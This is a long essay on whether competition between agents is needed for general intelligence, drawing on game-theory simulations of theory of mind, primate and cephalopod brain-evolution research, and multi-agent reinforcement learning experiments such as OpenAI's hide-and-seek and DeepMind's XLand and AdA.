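Rock-paper-scissors is a useful test because one player's gain is always the other's loss. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random, each with probability one third, can expect to win, tie and lose equally often against any opponent, for an average score of 0. This is the equilibrium strategy because if both players use it, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A player can follow it by rolling a die, without modelling the opponent.

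Doing better than a tie means finding a pattern in what the rival does. Suppose the rival plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

If a rival in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round, always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Over 100 rounds, the paper player earns about 25 points more than a player who chooses at random. But the paper player needs to know only how often the rival chooses rock, not why. Counting moves gives it an opponent model that predicts the rival's play without any theory of mind.

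Counting a rival's past moves stops working when the rival reacts to the player. A rival who notices that the player always plays paper will switch to scissors, and a player who relies on the old count will keep losing until the count reflects the change. A player who considers what the rival has noticed can predict the switch and play rock, though the rival may predict that too.

The economist Rosemarie Nagel studied this kind of reasoning in a 1995 experiment with guessing games. In the best-known version, every player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, and a player who thinks no further might choose 50. A player who expects the others to choose 50 will choose 33, one who expects 33 will choose 22, and one who expects 22 will choose 15. Continuing forever leads to 0, the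 equilibrium, where no player gains by changing their number alone.

The best choice depends on how many steps ahead the others reason. If three quarters of a large group say 33 and the rest say 22, the average is about 30 and the target about 20, so the players who said 22 win. Someone who reasoned one step further and said 15 would lose, and someone who said 0 would be further from the target than anyone else. The equilibrium strategy guarantees an average tie in rock-paper-scissors, but it guarantees nothing here, because the game has many players and the others may not be at equilibrium.

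Even in this game, a player can use a record of earlier rounds in place of some reasoning about the other players. If the target has fallen by a third in every round, the player can extend the trend without considering what anyone else is thinking.

Competition therefore rewards agents for modelling their rivals when those rivals depart from equilibrium in ways that depend on their beliefs. Modelling helps most when rivals change strategy faster than a record of their past moves can show, or when there is no record. It doesn't help against a rival who plays at random, or when one move is best whatever the others do. If a rival never changes strategy, counting their past moves is enough.

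### How many levels of reasoning pay

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij measured the value of each further level of theory of mind by programming agents with different levels and making them play each other. Suppose agent A is playing rock-paper-scissors against agent B:

- With no theory of mind, A expects B to repeat itself. If B has mostly played paper, A plays scissors.
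- With first-order theory of mind, A considers what B expects. If A has mostly played paper, B should answer with scissors, so A plays rock.
- With second-order theory of mind, A considers what B thinks A expects. If B has mostly played paper, B should expect scissors from A and switch to rock, so A plays paper.

The agents did not know in advance how deeply their opponents reasoned. Each agent made a prediction at every level of reasoning it could use and came to rely more on the levels that predicted well. Each also had a learning speed between 0 and 1, which set how much weight it gave to the latest round. At a speed of 0.6, an agent that put the chance of scissors at 10% would raise it to 64% after seeing scissors once.

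The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and Limited Bidding. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses each token once, and the higher token wins the round. A player who uses the 5 early can't lose that round but has a weaker hand for the rest of the game. In every game, an agent that chose at random could guarantee an average score of zero. The table shows agents' scores against opponents one level below them, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

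| Level of theory of mind | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First against none | Wins almost every round if both learn fast | Wins on average unless it learns very slowly |
| Second against first | Slightly smaller advantage | Average score 0.13 lower than in the row above |
| Third against second | Small advantage, with scores above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns | Scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
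| Fourth against third | The faster learner usually wins | No advantage |

The first two levels give an agent a clear advantage, and the third adds little. De Weerd and colleagues trace this to how a second-order agent behaves when it is losing. When none of its predictions hold, it loses confidence in them and goes back to simpler play. If the opponent tries to exploit that, the agent's predictions start working again. It therefore keeps changing strategy, which makes it hard to model.

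The third level of reasoning added little even in the five-move games, so the limit of three possible predictions in rock-paper-scissors may not explain why deeper reasoning failed there. In one of the five-move games, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each move loses to two others, so an agent that knows exactly which move its opponent expects still can't tell which of the two winning replies the opponent will choose. In earlier simulations with a different rule for choosing moves, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, found that a first-order agent's best average score fell from 0.9 in the ordinary game to 0.3 in this one.

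A rock-paper-scissors tournament between computer programs in 2000 gives some support from outside the simulations. Random play earned only an average score. The winning program looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and also allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

On the other hand, de Weerd and colleagues found that in simple games an agent seems to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from theory of mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not supply. These results fit the premise that the best way to predict a reasoning rival is to model its reasoning, but only in games complicated enough to need it. The players' reasoning must also be limited for modelling to help. Two perfectly rational players, each knowing that the other is rational, would play Limited Bidding at random, leaving no pattern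 for either to find.

In a summary of the study, de Weerd and colleagues conclude that competition can encourage higher-order theory of mind to emerge. The simulations show that an agent would benefit from having it, which is a condition for its evolution. But the programmers built each level of theory of mind into the agents, so the simulations don't show it emerging or test whether training would produce it without such help.

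People also seem to stop after a few levels of reasoning. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge note that the best reply to an opponent is to reason one level deeper, but that people are slow to go beyond the first level. *Theory of mind in the Mod game* notes that simulated agents gain greatly from the second level, while people in one-off games appear to reason less deeply. The Mod game is like rock-paper-scissors with more options. Two people can play it by each choosing a number from 1 to 24. When people played it against programs that reasoned at different levels, they adapted their own level to the program's.

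### Whether the skill carries over

De Weerd's agents had second-order theory of mind but could only play simple games, so an agent can model a rival without being generally intelligent. The step from modelling rivals to general intelligence is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

The best reason to believe that competition could produce general intelligence is that modelling rivals in a richer world might require broad understanding. To predict where a rival will look for food, an agent has to know what the rival knows about the terrain, the seasons and the other agents, so it has to understand these things too. If the rival can reason about any subject, the agent might have to do the same. Ngo expects such training to develop abstraction, long-term memory and theory of mind. An agent with these skills would need relatively little further practice to do useful work, just as people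 need only a few years to learn jobs that did not exist when their brains evolved.

Advocates of text prediction make nearly the same argument about authors. If general intelligence comes from having to predict beings that reason, then a language model has to do this with every document it reads. But a rival changes its plans once the agent can predict them, while a text stays the same however well the model predicts it. Text already provides plenty of minds to model, so the case for competition must rest on what the rival's response adds.

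The history of game-playing programs is evidence against skills learned through competition transferring easily to other tasks. Ngo points out that researchers often expected a task to require general intelligence and then found that it didn't. The programs built for chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft were good at their game and little else. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, trained in games of enormous depth against an opponent that improved exactly as fast as it did, but it learned nothing about the world beyond the board. One could fairly reply that there is nothing else to learn from a board game, but then much of the effect that the argument attributes to rivals comes from the variety of the world.

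### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo treats this as part of a broader question about which environments lead to general intelligence. The answer depends on how much better a general intelligence would do in an environment than a narrow one, and on whether training could produce it. For example, a general intelligence might be the best possible forager, but at each small step of training, a network might gain more by learning a slightly better route between trees it already knows than by becoming more general. It could end up learning excellent routes without developing any general understanding.

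Ngo's easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence has a large advantage and can be reached in small steps. His hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, so most models will get stuck with narrow skills unless their environment has special features. Ngo finds the hard paths hypothesis plausible, though he is unsure. He doesn't think human existence refutes it, because anyone able to consider the hypothesis must have come from an environment that led to general intelligence, however rare such environments are.

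The claim that general intelligence requires competition is a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, with competition as the special feature that training must have. Ngo suggests competition as one candidate for that feature, alongside realistic simulations and particular kinds of human feedback. Even if he is right that paths are hard, the required feature may not be competition.

A reader replied under Ngo's post that environments were not what held AI back. The reader argued that researchers had never lacked a program implementing the rules of Go, that the best general methods still could not solve some Atari games that had been available for years, and that GPT-3 had not needed a full pass through its training text. If researchers had run out of problems, the reader added, they would be complaining. Ngo granted that his claim was much weaker for the present, but said he was thinking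 of the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years more advanced. If not, he said, environments would become the bottleneck.

DeepSeek's later success came from training its model on problems with checkable answers, rather than from changing the network's design. This gives some support to Ngo's emphasis on environments. But the problems involved no opponents, so the example doesn't support the claim that competition is necessary.

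Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI safety, commented that GPT-3 showed a good deal of generality and that he now thought the right environment was less likely to be hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had already made the environment seem somewhat less important than he had thought. GPT-3's environment was text, with no rivals in it. If a model can become fairly general by predicting documents, general intelligence may be easy enough to reach without competition between agents.

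Another commenter added that agents without a language face a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking is pointless unless someone is trying to understand, and trying to understand is pointless unless someone has something to say. Ngo's food gatherers would have to solve this before they could form much of a coalition, whereas a model trained on text gets language ready-made. Ngo accepted the point and edited his post, but he still thought it quite plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced a model that could reason. He saw GPT-3's fluency, like AlphaGo's skill at Go, as evidence that a system can do well at a task without general intelligence, though he considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence than AlphaGo.

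### Whether cooperation would do the same work

Agents that aren't rivals can also have a reason to model each other. Suppose the two berry gatherers pool everything they collect. They get 20 berries if they go to different patches, but only 12 if they both go to the larger one and 8 if they both go to the smaller one. So each needs to predict where the other will go, even though they want the same thing. Similarly, a teacher has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood.

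Partners may not have to keep modeling each other, however. They want to be predictable, so they can settle on a rule that one of them always takes the larger patch, and then stop thinking about each other. A rival wants to be unpredictable, because others can exploit any pattern they see. This is the best reason to think that competition does something cooperation can't, but it applies only when the task stays the same. If the patches change every day, or the teacher gets a new pupil, the partners have to start predicting each other again.

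Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one problem of cooperation creates another. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, for a net gain of 8, while the group loses 10. If everyone adds cows, the pasture is ruined. The herders can agree to punish anyone who adds a cow, but punishing takes effort, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. They can hire a guard, but then someone has to watch the guard. To deal with each new problem, the herders have to predict who will cheat and who will object.

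These herders both cooperate and compete, since each gains from cheating the others. People who think competition is necessary for general intelligence could count this as competition for a scarce resource. Such mixed situations offer many opportunities for deception. In an experiment using a version of the Mod game designed to study cooperation and deception, players lied and refused to cooperate in most rounds, even though cooperating earned points faster.

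Cooperation can also be harder to learn from scratch. If two agents explore independently and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stumbling on its half of a joint skill, the chance that both do so at the same time is one in a million. Ngo also mentions in *AGIs as collectives* that an agent that starts to learn something new may get in its teammates' way, and that the resulting drop in reward teaches it to stop. An autocurriculum needs the task to get harder, as it does when a rival improves, but a partner's improvement often makes the task easier.

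These are reasons to expect agents to learn to model each other more reliably through competition than through cooperation, but they don't show that cooperation would fail. De Weerd and colleagues tested only games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and left teamwork and negotiation to later work. Ngo attributes much of what people have achieved to cooperation. In his account, humans prevailed over chimpanzees because millions of people built up a shared culture, not because any one person was clever enough to take over the world.

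If cooperating with other agents creates the same pressure to model them as competing does, then competition itself is not what general intelligence requires. Defenders of the necessity claim could instead say that general intelligence requires other agents, whether they help or hinder. But that claim is weaker, because two gatherers who pool their berries would meet the requirement without competing.

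## What human evolution shows about competition and intelligence

Humans are the only generally intelligent species we know of, and they evolved among rivals for the same food and mates. Much of the appeal of the idea that general intelligence requires competition comes from this example. But biologists still disagree about what part rivalry played in making humans intelligent. Some think the human brain grew because food was hard to find, others because living in groups was complicated, and others because people had so much to learn from each other.

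### The social intelligence hypothesis

*The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) begins with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors round scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered cheaper ones. Humphrey, a psychologist, thought that evolution also removes excess capacity, so if apes are cleverer than they need to be to find food, they must need the cleverness for something else. He thought creative intelligence evolved to deal with other members of the group, rather than to solve technical problems like those Robinson Crusoe faced before Friday arrived.

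Humphrey also wrote, in his own summary, that ways of thinking suited to social problems affect how people and other primates treat inanimate things, "for better or worse". This is an early version of the premise that skill at modelling rivals carries over to other problems. People can do things that no ancestor needed to do, such as advanced mathematics, so some evolutionary pressure produced abilities that transfer, but that pressure need not have been social.

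In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten published *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection of papers on the idea. Monkeys and apes deceive each other and form alliances against rivals, much as Machiavelli advised rulers to do. Byrne and Nadia Corp later found more deception in primate species with a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with learning and reasoning (University of St Andrews, *Monkeying around*).

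The name "Machiavellian intelligence" makes the hypothesis sound more competitive than it is. Byrne's (2018) retrospective describes it as the idea that general intelligence is an adaptation to living in groups, which animals do for other reasons, such as safety from predators. The hypothesis covers cooperation as well as competition, since an ape that defeats a rival with an ally's help also has to keep the ally. It concerns how intelligence evolved in primates and doesn't address whether intelligence could arise in some other way.

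The best-known evidence linking group size to brain size in primates comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992, he compared average group size across 38 genera of primates with the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Genera with larger groups had relatively larger neocortices, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference. One possible reason is that larger groups have disproportionately more relationships to keep track of. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. But species may instead have evolved large brains for other reasons, which then allowed them to live in larger groups.

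### Diet against group size

A larger comparison did not support the link between brain size and group size. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used data on more than 140 species, whereas earlier studies had used at most 43, as DeCasien told Smithsonian Magazine. After accounting for body size and the resemblance between closely related species, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size.

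DeCasien had started from two conflicting findings, which she describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another in species where both sexes have several mates. Both research teams said their results supported the social brain hypothesis, as biologists call Dunbar's version. A hypothesis that can accommodate both results needs to explain more clearly what makes social life demanding.

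Eating fruit could favor larger brains in two ways. Fruit ripens at particular places and times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than picking leaves. It also supplies more energy than leaves, which could help an animal sustain a large brain that is useful for something else.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual statistical methods treat each species as if it had adapted instantly to its present way of life. A monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. They used a method that allows for such delays on 128 species and found that both diet and mating system affected brain size. Together with group size, these explained about a third of the variation left after accounting for body size. Species with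 more complex mating systems generally had larger brains, while leaf-eaters had smaller ones, perhaps because a large gut leaves less energy for the brain. Group size had a slight effect, opposite to the one Dunbar predicted. Doubling it would make brains 2.7% smaller over the 73 million years the study covers.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social measures correlated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar still argues, in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), that larger groups drove the growth of primate brains and that a fruit diet made it possible.

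Different pressures may also have shaped different parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) used the distance a species travels each day to estimate how hard its food is to find, and population density to estimate how demanding its social life is. Species that travel farther tended to have larger brains overall and larger versions of both regions. Only the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, had a size as strongly linked to density as to distance.

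Many octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live alone, breed once and die young, yet as a group they have some of the largest brains for their body size among invertebrates. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, where there is more to eat and the surroundings are more complicated. It found no link between brain size and measures of social life. Basava and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, but it counts against the idea that large brains require a social life. Opponents could still play a role, since an octopus has to catch prey and escape predators. The social account also has support outside primates, as *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) found that more social wild fish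 had larger brains than less social members of the same species.

### Simulating the growth of the human brain

Living species may be a poor guide to human ancestors. The human brain tripled in size over about four million years, and this happened in only one lineage. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) argue that the causes may have been unique to that lineage, and that researchers should simulate its evolution instead of looking for more correlations.

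González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, had built such a simulation. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A brain is expensive, at rates taken from human data, but it lets her learn skills, and skills bring in more energy when she faces a challenge. The researchers varied the mix of four kinds of challenge until the model produced adults with human brain and body sizes. This was the mix that fitted best:

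| Challenge | Example | Share of challenges | Effect on the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Enlarges it |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Shrinks it |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a rival | About 0% | Can enlarge it, but leaves the body too small |
| Competition between groups | Two people against two others | 10% | Shrinks it |

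The percentages show how often the simulated individuals faced each challenge, not how much each contributed to brain size. Cooperative challenges were 30% of the total but made the brain smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of using energy to grow a larger brain.

McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that competition did poorly because, when rivals improve too, each gain in skill brings in less extra energy. Nuts do not get harder to crack as animals get better at cracking them. Advocates of self-play value the autocurriculum that rivals create by making the problem harder, but for an animal this can make a large brain not worth the energy it uses. In some of the simulations, brain size went up and down in cycles or collapsed, and individuals put their energy into breeding early instead.

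McElreath warns that some of the results are sensitive to details, such as how skill translates into reproductive success. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow evolution over time, not just its end point. The extended model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. In it, natural selection favoured fertility, which depended on the number of mature egg follicles, and never directly favoured a larger brain. When food was hard to get and learning continued to bring benefits, the genetic changes that increased fertility later in development also enlarged the brain as a by-product.

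That conclusion partly reflects how González-Forero built the model. Everyone in the model has the same chance of survival and only the follicles determine fertility, so selection can act directly only on them. He still attributes the growth of the brain to a difficult environment and probably culture, rather than to rivalry.

### Learning from others

In these simulations, a human-sized brain evolves only if learning continues to bring good returns as skills build up. Someone learning alone may soon run out of things to discover, but she can go on learning for years from skilled people around her. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the returns high, although their model does not include teaching or imitation.

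*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explicitly models learning from others, assuming that a larger brain is a greater burden but can store more useful knowledge, which an animal either works out alone or copies. As Basava and colleagues explain, under most conditions in the model, animals evolve to rely on their own learning, and they can still evolve large brains where knowledge leads to plenty of food. Under a smaller range of conditions, animals learn mostly from each other, provided they can copy accurately. Under a very narrow range, knowledge accumulates across generations, and larger brains and richer culture reinforce each other. Humans follow this last pattern, which requires contact with people who know different amounts, so that there is always someone worth copying.

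If this is right, other people mattered mainly as sources of knowledge. A learner may need theory of mind to see what a skilled toolmaker is trying to do, even when the two are not rivals.

### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

Researchers study brain size partly because they cannot give an extinct ancestor an intelligence test, but brain size is a rough substitute. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people and use more of their brains to run their bodies, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out. Adjusting for body size puts humans first, but it also puts capuchin monkeys above gorillas, which does not match their mental abilities. González-Forero and Gardner put the Neanderthal brain at 1.44 kg and the modern human brain at 1.31 kg.

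Direct tests of behaviour do not settle the dispute either. Basava and colleagues cite a study of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control, relative brain size was only weakly related to it, and group size was unrelated. That casts doubt on both the relative measure behind DeCasien's result and Dunbar's link between group size and intelligence. But they also cite a recent review of many studies that found better cognition in more social animals, whichever measure the researchers used.

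Brain size is of some relevance to intelligence, since larger brains tend to have more neurons. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare this to adding parameters to an artificial network. But an explanation of why the human brain grew to 1.3 kg may not explain why humans can learn algebra.

### The anthropic objection

Even if rivalry was decisive in human evolution, the human case would be weak evidence about intelligence in general because, as Ngo pointed out, anyone able to ask the question had ancestors who became intelligent. If animals competed on a million planets, everyone who wondered where general intelligence came from would live on a planet where it had evolved, whether that happened on half of the planets or only one. Our existence therefore shows that an environment like ours can produce general intelligence, but not that it usually does.

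Human evolution cannot show that competition is necessary for general intelligence. Testing that claim would require a case without competition, and evolution offers none. Natural selection is itself a contest to leave more descendants, so every evolved ability, including a plant's ability to turn towards light, arose under competition. But the claim is about competition in which agents must predict what their rivals will do, and plants compete without doing that.

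Other species may not be much better evidence, even though we are not descended from them. A reader of Ngo's post mentioned elephants, which are long-lived and social, have huge brains and can handle objects, but have not become generally intelligent. Another commenter replied that this is weak evidence by itself, because if elephants had become generally intelligent first, they would now be wondering why primates had not. To learn from the example, we would need to know whether elephants would become generally intelligent under better conditions.

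### Giving other animals human-sized brains

In Ngo's thought experiment, an animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, but its brain stays the same size and weight and needs no energy. The species then evolves for a hundred million years with no humans around, but only the organisation and contents of its brain can change. Many species should reach general intelligence under the easy paths hypothesis, while under the hard paths hypothesis most will only become better at what they already do.

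Ngo expects that most other species would never be able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. An octopus has arms that could use tools, but it lives mostly alone and would have little use for language. Dolphins are social but have no hands for using tools. Wolves might become such good hunters that more intelligence would hardly help them. Ngo doubts that language is very valuable even to social animals, since no species besides humans has a rudimentary one.

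Yet all these animals compete for food and mates. If Ngo is right, competition and a large enough brain are not sufficient, and our ancestors must have had something rarer as well. His candidates include cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, skilful fingers and a versatile voice. Competition could still be necessary, as one of several conditions that all had to be present. But in that case, developers who put competing agents in a simulated world might recreate only one of those conditions.

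Competition might also matter more in Ngo's thought experiment than he expects. In González-Forero and Gardner's simulations, arms races failed because brains needed too much energy. Ngo removes that constraint, so rivals might go on outwitting each other for much longer. His answer is an educated guess, because nobody can run the experiment.

### What carries over to machines

An artificial network is closer to Ngo's imaginary animals than to real ones, because it does not have to obtain its own energy. Engineers choose its size and pay for the electricity. The main reason competition failed in the simulations therefore does not apply to self-play, so the biological evidence against competition is weaker for machines than for our ancestors.

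The evidence for competition is also weaker when applied to machines, because the text a model trains on already contains language and the lessons of human rivalry. If culture made large brains worth having, text gives a model much of the same benefit without opponents. It also lets the model learn from more people than anyone could meet, and these people differ widely in how much they know.

Children absorb culture with brains that evolution has already shaped to learn from other people, through whatever mixture of foraging, cooperation and rivalry our ancestors went through. A transformer starts with random parameters, so it has to get both knowledge and the ability to use it from text.

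## What competing agents learned in simulated worlds

Researchers have tested the case for competition directly by putting agents that start with random parameters into simulated worlds with rivals that also learn. OpenAI and DeepMind ran most of these experiments between 2017 and 2023. The agents had no text to learn from, so nearly all their abilities came from playing. They became very good at their games. The argument for competition depends on those skills being useful for other things, but few of the experiments measured how useful they were.

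### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment with competing agents is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated floor with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can release it. It sees other agents and objects only within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and walls block its view.

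A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders gain 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents also lose points for straying too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents nevertheless learned to use both, in six phases:

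| Phase | Games played so far | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
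| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

OpenAI's researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing works because an agent can push itself along even while standing on a box, so if it grabs the box, the two slide together. The researchers doubt that this version of the game has a seventh phase.

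This is good evidence that rivals can give each other new problems, since each team's solution became the other's next difficulty. But the researchers repeated the experiment with less variety in the world. One hider and one seeker went through all six phases when the walls changed every game, but only two when there were no walls. The agents had a learning rival in both versions, so rivalry alone was not enough to produce the later phases.

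### Whether hide-and-seek taught anything else

OpenAI then gave the trained agents five new tests in the same simulated world. It compared them with agents that had no prior training and with agents trained by a form of artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. All the agents could practise on the new tests, so the comparison measured whether playing hide-and-seek had given the first group a head start.

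| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
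| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained agents, but slower to reach it |

The paper presents the scores as learning curves and describes the differences as "not drastic". The last result is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition produces general skills. Agents that had built shelters in millions of games took longer to learn to build one around a cylinder than agents with no experience of boxes. OpenAI's researchers think the skill was so closely tied to the rest of the game that further training could not easily separate it. They attribute the better results to the reuse of basic features, such as ways of representing objects, rather than the reuse of skills.

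Agents from each phase also took the tests. Performance on lock and return rose steadily, and agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than agents from the first, so competition seems to have improved their memory for places. But first-phase agents, which had not yet used a tool, learned the building tasks about as well as later ones. They were also much better at counting hidden boxes, an ability that later agents lost.

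All five tests involved a lone agent, so they could not show whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything about other minds. The experiment does support the weaker claim that competition helps. Agents rewarded for reaching new situations moved boxes a great deal when the researchers defined a situation by box positions alone, and much less when they defined it by everything an agent could observe. Competition led to tool use without the researchers having to specify which features of the world mattered.

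### One game at a time

Self-play has produced much stronger players than these in other games. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi with the same algorithm, but it needed a separate network for each game. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in StarCraft II. It had first learned to imitate records of human games, so it did not learn from competition alone. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 the same year. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, point out that such agents can cope with unfamiliar maps and opponents, but that their goal stays the same between training and testing. The agents may fail completely if it changes.

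These systems are narrow because their opponents improve but their world stays the same. In Go, playing a stronger opponent takes only finer judgement of positions and moves. StarCraft has hundreds of units and hidden information, so there is much more to learn, but even the best opponent can't introduce anything the game leaves out. The players would never need to read, for example, however long they competed.

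### Changing the world as well as the rivals

DeepMind tried to remove this limit with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which the landscape, the goals and the other players vary. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one while an opponent is in view. Each player knows only its own goal. Games range from purely competitive to purely cooperative, and many mix the two.

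Stooke and colleagues trained their agent on about 700,000 of these games. Throughout training, a program selected tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeded but could still improve. The other players included the best agents from earlier rounds of training, so the opponents also grew stronger. After training, the agent played games it had never seen, including capture the flag and a version of hide-and-seek, without further training. It scored in every test task that was humanly possible, although one successful step out of 900 counted as scoring.

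Further training gives a better idea of how much of the agent's learning transferred. On hand-designed tasks, the agent got 39% of the highest possible score at its first attempt and 77% after about half an hour of extra training. A new agent trained for the same half hour got 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. This advantage was much larger than the one hide-and-seek gave its players, though the new tasks still used XLand's familiar objects and physics.

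In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab with one of its gadgets and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just have a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps, and it fell into a chasm that lay between it and its target.

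When Stooke and colleagues removed the program that chose suitable tasks, performance on the weaker part of the test set fell by about 65%. They did not try removing the rivals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the rivals or the varied worlds produced the results.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, comes closer to an answer. It describes AdA, an agent trained in an extended version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. After training, AdA's parameters no longer change, so it has to discover the rules of each new task by experiment, using its memory of earlier attempts. The main version of AdA trained only on single-player tasks.

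DeepMind compared this solitary agent with people on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. They also solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training.

Task selection and variety did much of what rivals are supposed to do in training. AdA did far better when a program selected tasks at the limit of its abilities than when tasks were chosen at random. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also outperformed agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger model gained more from the bigger pool. A second version of AdA, also trained without rivals, practised on a mixture of solitary and fully cooperative tasks. Two copies of it learned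 to divide the work on unfamiliar tasks between them.

AdA learned to adapt quickly to unfamiliar rules by training on a varied enough supply of tasks, without rivals. Competition is meant to explain abilities like this one. But AdA is not generally intelligent, so it does not refute the claim that general intelligence requires competition, and the experiment doesn't show that rivals wouldn't have helped. DeepMind found that simple worlds limited how much larger models could improve, and suggested that other agents might be an important source of complexity in the future.

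Competition can also come from the program that chooses an agent's worlds, rather than from a rival inside them. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) studied programs that design or select worlds according to the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best score it could have got. If the agent scores 30 in a maze where 90 is possible, its regret is 60 and the maze is worth practising, but if 30 is the maximum, it has nothing left to learn there. Agents trained this way coped better with worlds they had not seen.

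In one method, an adversary designed racing tracks on which one driver would do much better than another, but it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the favoured driver. Choosing the hardest of many random tracks produced layouts closer to real Grand Prix circuits. Even when the designer is an adversary, the driver only has to learn the track, not predict the designer's goal.

### Competing for food

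The original proposal was about scarce resources, which most of these games lack. OpenAI tried a version of hide-and-seek in which the seekers gained 3 points for every piece of food they collected and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This took teamwork, but the hiders did not need to understand the seekers, because they trapped them before they could act.

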